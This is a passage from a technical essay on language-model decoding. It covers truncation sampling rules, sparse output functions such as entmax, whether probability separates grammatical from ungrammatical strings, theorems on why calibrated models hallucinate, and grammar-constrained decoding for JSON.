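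- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, takes tokens in order of probability and stops as soon as their total reaches p, often 0.9 or 0.95.
- Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed threshold ε.
- Eta sampling keeps every token whose probability is above η, where η is the smaller of ε and √ε × exp(−H).

H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, minus the sum of P(x) × ln P(x) over the vocabulary. It measures how widely the probability is spread. If 10,000 tokens are equally likely, exp(−H) is 1/10,000, the probability of each. Eta sampling thus lowers its threshold when the model has many options. (Hewitt and colleagues allow any constant up to 1 in front of exp(−H) and use √ε in their experiments.)

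The prompt "My name" shows a weakness of top-p. GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so with p at 0.95 top-p keeps only that word. It discards "'s" and "was", although "My name was" is a good way to start a sentence. Top-p can discard a token with a probability of almost 1 − p, which is high for a single token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.0003 keeps both "'s" and "was".

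Epsilon sampling fails in the opposite situation, when thousands of words are plausible and each has a tiny probability, as after the single word "The". Two invented distributions over 50,000 tokens show how the rules compare. In the peaked one, one token has probability 0.96, four others have 0.009 each, and the rest share 0.004. In the flat one, 10,000 tokens share almost all the probability equally.

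| Rule | Tokens kept, peaked | Tokens kept, flat |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 1 | about 9,500 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 5 | 0 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0003 | 5 | 10,000 |

Top-k keeps 45 junk tokens in the peaked case and discards 9,950 good ones in the flat case. Epsilon sampling keeps no tokens in the flat case, so software would have to fall back on the most likely one. Eta sampling does well in both cases, though I chose round numbers that suit it, and a real distribution has no clean gap between good tokens and junk.

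Another rule, typical decoding, keeps tokens in order of how close their surprise, −ln P(x), is to the distribution's entropy, stopping when their total probability reaches p. It can discard the most likely token.

In tests with four sizes of GPT-2, the truncation rules differed less from each other than from untruncated sampling. Hewitt and colleagues used MAUVE, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human text. For the smallest model, untruncated sampling scored 0.589, top-p about 0.88 and eta sampling 0.880. Human judges who compared the endings of long documents by GPT-2 large preferred eta sampling to top-p by 53% to 40%. The gap was wider when the prompt already repeated itself. When the prompt was a biography with its last three tokens repeated five more times, the same model kept repeating itself in 47% of completions under top-p and 26%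 under eta sampling, because top-p often left only the word that continued the loop.

Strict truncation can also help. When the prompt listed countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that top-p may suit question answering better.

The epsilon sampling thresholds that worked best, 0.0003 to 0.0009, are also much higher than the theory suggests. They are roughly 75 to 225 times the maximum probability that the idealised model gives for impossible tokens, which is four in a million. Either the real noise is far from uniform, or dropping some rare but legitimate words improves the text.

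### Using the output layer to find bad tokens

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) defends thresholds without assuming uniform noise. Suppose the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than a factor of F. The true probabilities of the possible tokens sum to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least 1/F in total. That leaves at most 1 − 1/F for any impossible token, so a threshold at that level excludes them all.

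This condition is very demanding at the thresholds people use. A threshold of 0.0009 meets it only if the model never underestimates any token's probability by more than about 0.09%. If the model sometimes gives a token half its true probability, the safe threshold rises to 0.5, which at most one token can exceed. The theorem gives a reason to use a threshold, but it doesn't guarantee that the usual thresholds are safe.

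When a model ranks a bad token above a good one, any threshold that removes the bad token also removes the good one. Finlayson and colleagues propose basis-aware truncation to address this. It uses the softmax bottleneck, the limit that a narrow output layer places on the model's distributions. If the hidden state minimises log loss, the tokens' output weights have the same average under the model's distribution as under the true one. The true distribution must then be one of those with that average, so a token is possible if all of them give it some probability.

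Their toy model has three tokens and a hidden state with one entry. The tokens' output weights are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, so the probability-weighted average of the weights is about 0.585. They also assume that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's.

The token with probability 0.33 could be impossible, because the distribution 0, 0.70, 0.30 has the right average and respects the limit. If the 0.17 token were impossible, the 0.33 token would need a true probability of about 0.78 to keep the average right, but the limit allows it only 0.63. If the 0.50 token were impossible, the average could not exceed 0.55, which is too low. The method therefore keeps the 0.50 and 0.17 tokens and rejects the 0.33 token. A plain threshold based on the same factor of 1.9 would be 0.47 and keep only the 0.50 token.

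This conflicts with the near-uniform noise account, in which a likely token is never a bad one. The evidence for the more structured account is modest. With each method at its best setting, none consistently scored highest on MAUVE across sizes of GPT-2. When Finlayson and colleagues truncated more severely, the basis-aware version of eta sampling scored about two to three points out of 100 higher than the ordinary version at all four sizes. Using more of the output layer's constraints raised the score further. Human judges barely distinguished the two versions at the severe setting (48% to 47%).

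The method is also slow. Testing a token means solving an optimisation problem, which took over a minute with all the constraints. Finlayson and colleagues cut this to about a second by keeping roughly 20 constraints. Likely tokens can skip the test, so the average time was about 0.1 seconds per token.

### Which controls developers still have

Anyone who runs a model on their own machine has the logits and can apply any of these rules. Users of commercial models can change only the sampling settings that the company's interface accepts, and several companies have been removing these settings. They usually include temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. Temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter but creates no zeros.

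Anthropic let developers set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter reports the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers cannot use temperature or top-p with them. The sample code in TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, part of a programming library's documentation, passes both temperature and top-p to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

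A company that accepts no such settings may still truncate on its own servers. Developers then cannot choose the rule and may have no way to find out what it is.

### Output functions that can return zero

Truncation adds zeros after training. Other output functions can produce them directly, and a comparison with softmax explains what normally prevents them. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, treat each sampling method as the solution to an optimisation problem. The sampler chooses the distribution q over next tokens that maximises

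average logit under q − penalty(q).

With no penalty, the optimal distribution q puts all its probability on the token with the highest logit. If the penalty is minus the entropy of q, the optimal q is the softmax of the logits.

The entropy term rules out zeros because its slope is infinite at zero probability. Suppose "yes", "no" and EOS have logits 1, 0.5 and −1 and start with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Moving 0.001 of probability from "yes" to EOS lowers the average logit by 0.002 but raises the entropy by about 0.0076, so the sum of the two increases. The smaller the move, the larger the entropy gain per unit of probability moved, so giving a token some tiny probability increases the sum however low its logit is. Top-k and top-p maximize the same sum, with the added constraint that q is zero outside the tokens they keep.

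Sparsemax replaces the entropy term with a quadratic penalty, half the sum of the squared probabilities. The penalty's slope at zero is zero, so a low-scoring token need not get any probability. In the solution Ji and colleagues derive, each token's probability is its logit minus a cutoff c, or zero if its logit is below c. The value of c makes the probabilities sum to one. For our logits, suppose that only "yes" and "no" are above the cutoff. Then (1 − c) + (0.5 − c) = 1, so c is 0.25. EOS, at −1, is below the cutoff, which confirms the assumption. The probabilities are 0.75 for "yes", 0.25 for "no" and 0 for EOS.

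Entmax is a family of functions with a parameter α. It equals softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2, and any α above 1 can produce zero probabilities.

| Function | yes | no | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.674 | 0.326 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |

Developers cannot train such a model with log loss, because the loss would become infinite the first time the model gave the correct token zero probability. Entmax has its own loss, which stays finite in this case. If EOS turns out to be the correct token in the sparsemax example, the loss is about 2.06, and training then raises the EOS logit, which can correct the mistake. The entmax loss reaches zero once the correct token's logit exceeds all others by at least 1/(α − 1), which is 2 for α = 1.5, whereas log loss under softmax always stays above zero.

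In *Sparse Text Generation*, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 with entmax and sampled from it without further truncation. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, the model kept an average of 2,532 of its 50,257 tokens at each step, compared with 562 for top-p and 50 for top-k. The entmax model kept as few as one token and as many as 28,000 or more, depending on the context.

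Evaluating such a model brings back the original problem, because perplexity is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any word in the test text. Martins and colleagues therefore used epsilon-perplexity, which removes the zeros by adding a small constant ε to every token's probability and rescaling. This is the same as mixing in a uniform distribution, as in the bigram table. On the Wikipedia test set, entmax scored 13.23 (lower is better), softmax 13.29, top-p 15.51 and top-k 21.90. On a smaller Wikipedia set, softmax did better than entmax, 12.74 to 13.91.

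Judges who rated continuations of 100 stories on a five-point scale gave entmax 3.6 for engagement and top-p 3.2, and scored the two equally for fluency. The benefit depended on using entmax in both training and sampling. When Martins and colleagues applied it only at sampling time, to a model trained with log loss, epsilon-perplexity rose from 13.23 to 20.69.

Translation is a clearer case of a harmful nonzero probability. A translation model with softmax always gives some probability to an empty translation, in which the end-of-sequence token (EOS) comes first. A full translation needs many tokens, and its probability shrinks with each one. If it has thirty tokens with probability 0.6 each, its total probability is about 2 × 10^−7. An EOS probability of only 10^−5 at the first step would then make the empty translation more likely than the full one.

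Tezekbayev, Nikoulina and colleagues (2021), in *Speeding Up Entmax*, counted how often a model rated the empty string above the translation found by beam search, a method that keeps several promising partial translations at once. With softmax, this happened for 7.5% of German–English examples, 29.8% of English–German and 31.7% of English–Russian. With entmax at α = 1.5, it happened for 0%, 0.2% and 0%. Entmax translated English–German about as well as softmax did, and the other two pairs better. But softmax was almost twice as fast, because entmax has to sort the logits to find its cutoff. Tezekbayev and colleagues removed most of this delay by fixing the cutoff in advance, though the outputs then no longer sum exactly to one.

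### What the zeros depend on

Entmax nearly eliminates empty translations, but the 0.2% that remain show that the model has not learned a rule against them. Entmax gives EOS zero probability when its logit falls far enough below the others, and a different source sentence can raise that logit back above the cutoff. With both entmax and truncation, each zero applies after one particular prefix and depends only on how the model scores the tokens there.

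Truncation can therefore remove a necessary token. In the yes/no model with repeating scores, "yes" and "no" together have a probability of 0.922, so top-p with p at 0.9 discards EOS at every step. A model that was certain to stop eventually now never stops. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work that found truncation could put probability on endless sequences in this way. They also warn that truncation may stop a model from mentioning rare names and topics, and that it is very hard to work out which whole sequences a rule excludes.

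Truncation keeps out invalid text only to the extent that the model already assigns it low probability. If a model gives a probability of 0.3 to a bracket that breaks a program's syntax, none of these rules will remove it at ordinary settings, and most will remove the correct bracket if its probability is 0.0001. Likewise, if a prompt makes a dangerous recipe the most probable continuation, truncation makes it even more probable.

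## Whether probability separates valid strings from invalid ones

Truncation applies a cut-off to one token at a time. A cut-off on the probability of whole strings would be more useful if every valid string scored above it and every invalid string scored below it. Developers could then use the model in place of a grammar to identify valid strings, and it would hardly matter that the model gives every string a nonzero probability.

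### Chomsky's two sentences

In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". English speakers accept the first as a sentence, although it makes no sense, and reject the second. Presumably nobody had used either before, and Chomsky argued that a statistical model could not tell them apart. He was right about models based on raw counts, which give both sentences zero probability because both contain unseen word pairs.

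Uniform smoothing wouldn't separate Chomsky's sentence from its reversal either, because it treats all unseen word pairs alike, but a model that generalises across similar words might. In 2000 Fernando Pereira tried the comparison with a Markov model, which predicts each word from the few before it. He had trained it on newspaper text, and *Construct a Sentence with Multiple Specified Words* (2022) reports that it gave Chomsky's sentence a much higher probability than ungrammatical orderings of the same words. *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the sentence was 200,000 times more probable than its reversal, which averages to a factor of about eleven for each of the five words.

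So a fairly simple statistical model can rank this pair correctly. (Nobody can repeat the test cleanly with a current model, because the model's training text will contain many copies of Chomsky's now-famous sentence.) But the comparison is easy because both strings have the same words and the same length, whereas a probability cut-off has to work for strings that differ in both.

### Long sentences defeat any cut-off

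Hu and colleagues explain why no probability cut-off works if sentences can be arbitrarily long. Any ungrammatical string with a positive probability is more probable than some grammatical sentences. For example, "dog the chased cat the" had a probability of one in a trillion in the seven-word model. Probabilities sum to at most one, so at most a trillion strings can be at least that probable. The five-rule grammar generates infinitely many sentences, so all but a finite number of them are less probable than the shuffled string.

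The sentences needn't be very long, either. If adding "in the garden" multiplies a sentence's probability by 1/20 each time, then the probability of "the dog chased the cat" drops below one in a trillion after eight additions.

This argument needs only one ungrammatical string with positive probability, not full support. It doesn't apply to strings of equal length, though, which are the ones Chomsky had in mind. He predicted that a ranking of them by probability would have grammatical and ungrammatical strings "scattered throughout the list".

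### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues explain the scatter by treating each string as the result of two steps. A speaker picks a message m and then puts it into words, either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = sum over all m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m).

If each message has exactly one grammatical wording, errors are rare, and a faulty wording usually stays close to the correct one, then a grammatical string has roughly the probability of its message. A string with one error has roughly the probability of its intended message multiplied by ε/K, where ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors the speaker could have made.

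Their example combines "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Of the eight resulting strings, only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. People on Earth mostly talk about one moon, so suppose the message about several moons is 1,000 times rarer than the message about the one moon. Suppose also that ε is 1% and K is 3. Some of the strings then compare as follows.

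| String | Grammatical? | Probability relative to "The moon emerges" |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | yes | 1 |
| The moon emerge | no | about 1/300 |
| The moons emerge | yes | about 1/1,000 |

Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical string "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", so any probability cut-off that accepts the grammatical string also accepts the ungrammatical one.

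The problem goes away if we compare two strings with the same message, because the message's probability cancels out. Linguists call two such strings a minimal pair if they differ by a single error, like "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge". These pairs have to be chosen carefully. With the figures above, "The moons emerges" also has a relative probability of about 1/300, because it is more likely to be a slip for "The moon emerges" than for "The moons emerge". A test that paired "The moons emerge" with "The moons emerges" would count the model as wrong on grammar, when the difference comes from the messages.

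### Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Their base models were the smallest GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B for English, and two smaller models for Chinese.

If a string's probability depends mostly on its message, the two strings in a pair should have similar probabilities, especially when they are close in meaning. The tests largely confirmed this in both languages. When the grammatical string was probable, the ungrammatical one tended to be probable too, and this correlation was generally weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning.

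The framework also predicts that the more probability drops within a pair, the less acceptable people should find the second sentence relative to the first. Hu and colleagues tested this using existing seven-point ratings of English examples from linguistics papers and Chinese examples from a syntax textbook, and found that the two drops were correlated. The correlation should also be weaker for pairs that differ more in meaning. It was in English, but they found no clear sign of this in Chinese.

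Last, they predicted that probability might separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up and pooled. They measured separation by the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the English sentences, this chance never exceeded 0.75 for either model with any of the five scores they used. Averaging over sentence length and correcting for how common each token is each helped a little. When the pairs were kept together, the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

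The framework explains why the result is weaker on pooled sentences. A grammatical sentence gets a higher probability than an unrelated ungrammatical one only if the penalty for the error is larger than any advantage the ungrammatical sentence has from a more probable message. An error that multiplies a sentence's probability by 1/300 lowers its log probability by about 8 bits, and starting a sentence with "Cordelia" instead of "He" might alone lower it by more than that.

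Poor separation is weak evidence for the framework, since a model that had learned no grammar would show it too. Most of the support comes from the results on matched pairs. Many of the test sentences are deliberately implausible or generated from templates, and probability would presumably separate ordinary prose from shuffled words much better.

### The critics' case

The linguist Evelina Leivada and her co-authors draw a different conclusion from the overlap. In a passage that Hu and colleagues quote, they argue that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another version, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. They say that if probability indicated grammaticality, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

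Roni Katzir calls the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality "entirely foreign" to language models. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, cite his demonstrations that a model can prefer a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one. But Katzir and Danny Fox have also noted that probability and grammaticality may sometimes align closely enough for probability to be informative.

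Leivada and colleagues are right that no probability threshold separates valid strings from invalid ones, which is what matters for controlling outputs. I don't think it follows that the models lack grammatical knowledge. The speaker in the moon example knows the grammar perfectly but slips 1% of the time, and a threshold fails on that speaker's sentences too.

The example also helps explain a puzzle that Hu and colleagues raise. Current models almost always write grammatical sentences under ordinary sampling, yet the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical strings overlap a lot. How often sampling produces an ungrammatical string depends on the total probability of all such strings, which can be small even if some of them are more probable than some correct sentences. The moon speaker's errors make up at most 1% of what they say, although "The moon emerge" is more probable than "The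 moons emerge".

### Grammaticality inside the network

A model's hidden states, from which it computes probabilities, might separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the probabilities do. Li and Kim tested this in 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took the hidden state at the punctuation mark ending each sentence, averaged it separately over grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and subtracted the ungrammatical average from the grammatical one. The difference gives a direction in the space of hidden states. Their classifier, called a probe, labels a new sentence grammatical if its hidden state, measured from the overall average, has a positive component in this direction.

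To check that the probe wasn't just detecting probability, they fitted it on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth of the available sentences and grammatical ones from the least probable fifth. A probe that tracked probability would have done no better than chance on new sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, and it rose in some.

The direction also carries over between constructions. In another experiment, Li and Kim fitted the probe on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentences, each about one grammatical contrast. They counted a success when the probe beat one fitted on shuffled labels by at least five points. The probe succeeded on 13% of the sets for the smallest model and 94% for Qwen3 14B.

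This is good evidence against Katzir's claim, at least for the larger models, but it doesn't give developers a grammar. In five of the strongest models, successful English probes were right about 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Kim kept the probe simple on purpose, so a more complex one might do better. They also haven't shown that the models use this direction when choosing the next token.

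### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

If validity means truth rather than grammaticality, a reader can no longer judge it from the string alone. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, remark that a model which gives every string a positive probability will necessarily hallucinate, meaning it will produce plausible falsehoods, with some positive probability. They add that hallucinations will be rare if this probability is small. Knowing that a model gives every string a positive probability therefore tells us almost nothing about how often it is wrong.

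Their theorem does give a rate for calibrated models and arbitrary facts. Arbitrary facts are those nobody could work out from other facts, such as what someone named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability on average.

Suppose a million training documents each state one true fact of this kind, and 200,000 of the facts appear in only one document. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of any further documents would state a fact that the training text lacks. A calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

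In the simplest version of the theorem, with probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n.

Here M is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents n, and C measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The fraction depends on the ratio of true statements of this kind to plausible false ones. In the example, M is 0.2 and 7/√n is 0.007. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, the third term is 0.0003. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time.

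Most of the assumptions make the model's task easier. The training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, and there are no prompts to mislead the model. But the theorem also requires unseen statements to be about equally likely to be true, though a weaker version allows some variation. This assumption fails if, for example, someone eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the pattern.

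Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be improved much. They describe an algorithm that memorises the facts in the training text, splits a fraction M of the probability equally among all unseen statements, and splits the rest equally among the memorised facts. It would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most M.

The theorem doesn't explain why models get arithmetic wrong, because rules determine the answer. It probably doesn't explain invented book and article titles either, since most real titles appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those errors may come from limited model capacity.

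### From generating to classifying

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to errors of every kind. It divides a finite set of plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. It then defines a classification test called "Is-It-Valid", in which half the examples come from the training distribution and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random.

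Any language model can take this test by way of a probability threshold. The classifier accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of the accepted strings under the model and their total under the training distribution, and it measures miscalibration at this one threshold.

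The bound comes from adding up the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Suppose it accepts a tenth of all errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have at least a tenth of the model's probability. Suppose also that a tenth of the training text consists of valid strings that the classifier rejects. The model then gives rejected strings at least a tenth of its probability, minus δ. Each rejected string has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the valid ones have at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest goes to errors. The bound has a factor of two because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test.

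Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model always answers with a date. For 80% of the people it is asked about, it gives the right date a probability of 1, and for everyone else it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold in the version of the theorem with prompts is 1/364. For the unknown people, the correct date has a probability of only 1/365, so the classifier rejects it. The classifier therefore gets 20% of the valid examples wrong, which is 10% of the whole test. Since δ is zero here, the bound is 2 × 0.1 − 1/364, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

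The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about people it doesn't know. If its training text always gave a date, δ would then be 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that a model that never errs cannot be calibrated. They point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" whenever neither can provide the answer.

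Base models tend to have a small δ because they are trained to minimize log loss. If the accepted strings had too much or too little probability in total, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so training could still improve the model. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

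For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues recover a bound like the earlier one and extend it to prompts. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound's correction terms become small only with a lot of data. With 364 wrong answers per question and a million training examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate for a calibrated model is only about 8%, rising to 18% with a hundred million examples.

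A model can also fail the test because it is too simple. A trigram model uses only "out of" to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases. If the two prompts are equally common and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible answers, the model will be wrong at least half the time. More data wouldn't fix this, but a model that uses earlier words can get both right.

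### Generating without identifying the language

These bounds apply to models built to match the distribution of their training text. A generator that only has to produce valid strings has an easier task and can do better. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved this in 2024 in a setting called generation in the limit, which doesn't involve probabilities.

An opponent secretly picks one language from a known list. The list may be infinite, and every language on it contains infinitely many strings. The opponent then shows the strings of the chosen language one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must produce a string it hasn't been shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the chosen language. The generator isn't told when it has reached that point or whether any output was valid.

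One strategy is to go down the list of languages and cross out any that lacks a string shown so far. At each step, the generator looks a little further down the list. It considers only the remaining languages that are contained in every remaining language above them, and it picks an unseen string from the last of these.

Each language listed above the true one either contains all of the true language or lacks at least one of its strings. If it lacks one, the opponent eventually shows that string, and the generator crosses the language out. Once all such languages are crossed out, the true language lies inside every remaining language above it, so the generator considers it. Any language the generator considers further down must lie inside the true one, so its choices are valid from then on. This argument ignores the computation needed to determine which languages lie inside which.

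The generator never identifies the true language. In 1967 E. Mark Gold showed that a learner cannot do so in this setting except for very restricted lists. For example, suppose the list contains the set of all whole numbers from 1 up, and every set made of all the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to some limit. A generator that always produces a new even number is never wrong, whichever set the opponent picked. But if the true set is all the whole numbers, it never produces an odd one.

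Suppose we also want breadth, meaning that the generator can eventually produce everything in the true set and nothing else. The opponent shows 1 and then even numbers until the generator's range is exactly 1 and the even numbers. If that never happens, the generator has failed on that set. If it does, the opponent shows 3 and more even numbers until the range is exactly 1, 3 and the even numbers, then does the same with 5, and so on. The opponent eventually shows every whole number, so the true set is all of them, but the generator's range was too small again and again and never settled on the right set.

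Later work found the same trade-off beyond this example. Kalai and colleagues report that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones, a failure called mode collapse. They cite results by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan.

Hu and colleagues see a connection with language models, which write grammatical text well but separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly. The parallel is loose because generation in the limit puts no bound on how long the generator takes to become reliable, and it lets the generator cover only a limited subset of the language's valid strings. A model trained with log loss can't limit its coverage this way because it has to give probability to whatever text comes next.

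### What zeros would change

If developers replaced softmax with a function that can return zero, such as entmax, the proof that a model must sometimes state a falsehood would no longer apply, because the proof requires at least one false string to have a positive probability. A probability threshold could then also separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, if the model gave zero probability to every ungrammatical string and to no grammatical one.

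The bounds on calibrated models would still hold if some strings had zero probability, because they apply to any distribution. In the birthday example, suppose the model gives zero probability to 300 randomly chosen dates for each person whose birthday it hasn't learned, and spreads its probability evenly over the other 65. The correct date is among those 65 with probability 65/365, and the model then picks it with probability 1/65. Its chance of being right is still 1/365, because the zeros were placed without any information about the correct date.

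The trade-off between validity and breadth doesn't depend on giving every string some probability either. The generator in the whole-number example can exclude any string, and it still can't settle on the right set because it receives only examples from the language. File formats and programming languages, however, have written rules that a developer can give to the software that selects the tokens.

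## Enforcing a grammar by masking tokens

At every step of generation, constrained decoding masks each token that would break a grammar, setting that token's probability to exactly zero. It is most often used to produce JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data as named fields, such as `{"ok":true}`. Programs can't read a JSON file if even one bracket is missing.

### The algorithm

A checker program runs alongside the model and decides which tokens may come next. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define these tokens precisely. If x is the output so far and L is the set of valid strings, a token v may come next when there is some string y such that

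x followed by v followed by y is in L.

The output so far doesn't have to be valid yet. `{"ok":` is not valid JSON, but something can still complete it. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Before generation, compile the grammar into a checker, which is either an automaton or a parser.
2. Find every token that leaves the output completable. Allow EOS only if the output is already a complete valid string.
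3. Set the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity.
4. Apply softmax, which gives the masked tokens zero and makes the remaining probabilities sum to one.
5. Draw a token, update the checker and go back to step 2, until the model draws EOS.

Suppose a format accepts only `{"ok":true}` and `{"ok":false}`, without spaces, and the vocabulary has 13 tokens: `{`, `{"`, `"`, `ok`, `":`, `:`, `true`, `false`, `fal`, `se`, `}`, `yes` and EOS. One possible run looks like this.

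| Output so far | Allowed tokens | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` or `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `ok` | `ok` |
| `{"ok` | `"` or `":` | `":` |
| `{"ok":` | `true`, `false` or `fal` | `fal` |
| `{"ok":fal` | `se` | `se` |
| `{"ok":false` | `}` | `}` |
| `{"ok":false}` | EOS | EOS |

When the mask leaves only one token, that token gets probability 1 however low its logit is. The model has a choice at three of the seven steps, and only the choice at the fourth affects the answer. Suppose that at this step it gives `yes` a probability of 0.5, `true` 0.3, `false` 0.08, `fal` 0.02 and all the others 0.1 in total. The probabilities of the allowed tokens, `true`, `false` and `fal`, add up to 0.4, so dividing each by 0.4 gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Masking keeps the ratios between allowed tokens the same within a step, but it can change which answers are likely over a whole string.

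The guarantee follows from the second step. The empty output is completable as long as the grammar accepts at least one string, and every allowed token keeps the output completable. There is always an allowed token, because real vocabularies include every single character or byte and can therefore spell out any completion. EOS can only follow a complete string. So every output that ends with EOS is valid, even if the model knows nothing about the format. A network with random weights would produce valid JSON under the same mask. (Software has to mask before it truncates, since truncation could otherwise discard every allowed token.)

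### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

Most parsers work in two stages. A lexer first groups characters into terminals, the grammar's basic symbols, such as a number, a keyword or a quoted string. The parser then checks whether the terminals are in a permitted order. A model's tokeniser is built without reference to these terminals, so its tokens may not match them. In the run above, `{"` is a brace plus the first character of a quoted string, and `fal` is only part of a keyword.

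*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in such systems. In its small example, the terminal B is an `a` followed by one or more `b`s, and the terminal C is an `a` followed by one or more `c`s. The grammar accepts BC, BCBC and so on. The model's tokens are `a`, `b`, `c`, `ab`, `ac` and `aba`. If the output so far is `ab`, the checker has to work out the following.

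| Next token | Resulting text | In terminals | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | aba | B, then the start of a B or a C | yes |
| `b` | abb | a longer B | yes |
| `c` | abc | none | no |
| `ab` | abab | B B | no |
| `ac` | abac | B C | yes |
| `aba` | ababa | B B, then the start of another terminal | no |

The token `a` is allowed because a `c` can still follow it. The token `aba` is not allowed here, but it would be allowed at the start, where it forms a B and the beginning of a C.

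One shortcut is to rewrite the grammar in tokens by running the tokeniser on each of its symbols. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) did this and had trouble with strings that have several tokenisations. Three opening brackets in a row can be one token, two tokens or three, and a grammar written with single brackets masks the one-token and two-token versions, even if the model gives one of them a much higher probability. The paper's workaround, which it describes as "not principled", was to put spaces between the brackets.

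### Checking the whole vocabulary in time

Each time the model generates a token, the simplest checker calls the parser once for every token in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues give vocabulary sizes of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, 151,000 for the Qwen models and 262,000 for Gemma 3. With Gemma 3's vocabulary, an output of 1,000 tokens would need 262 million parser calls.

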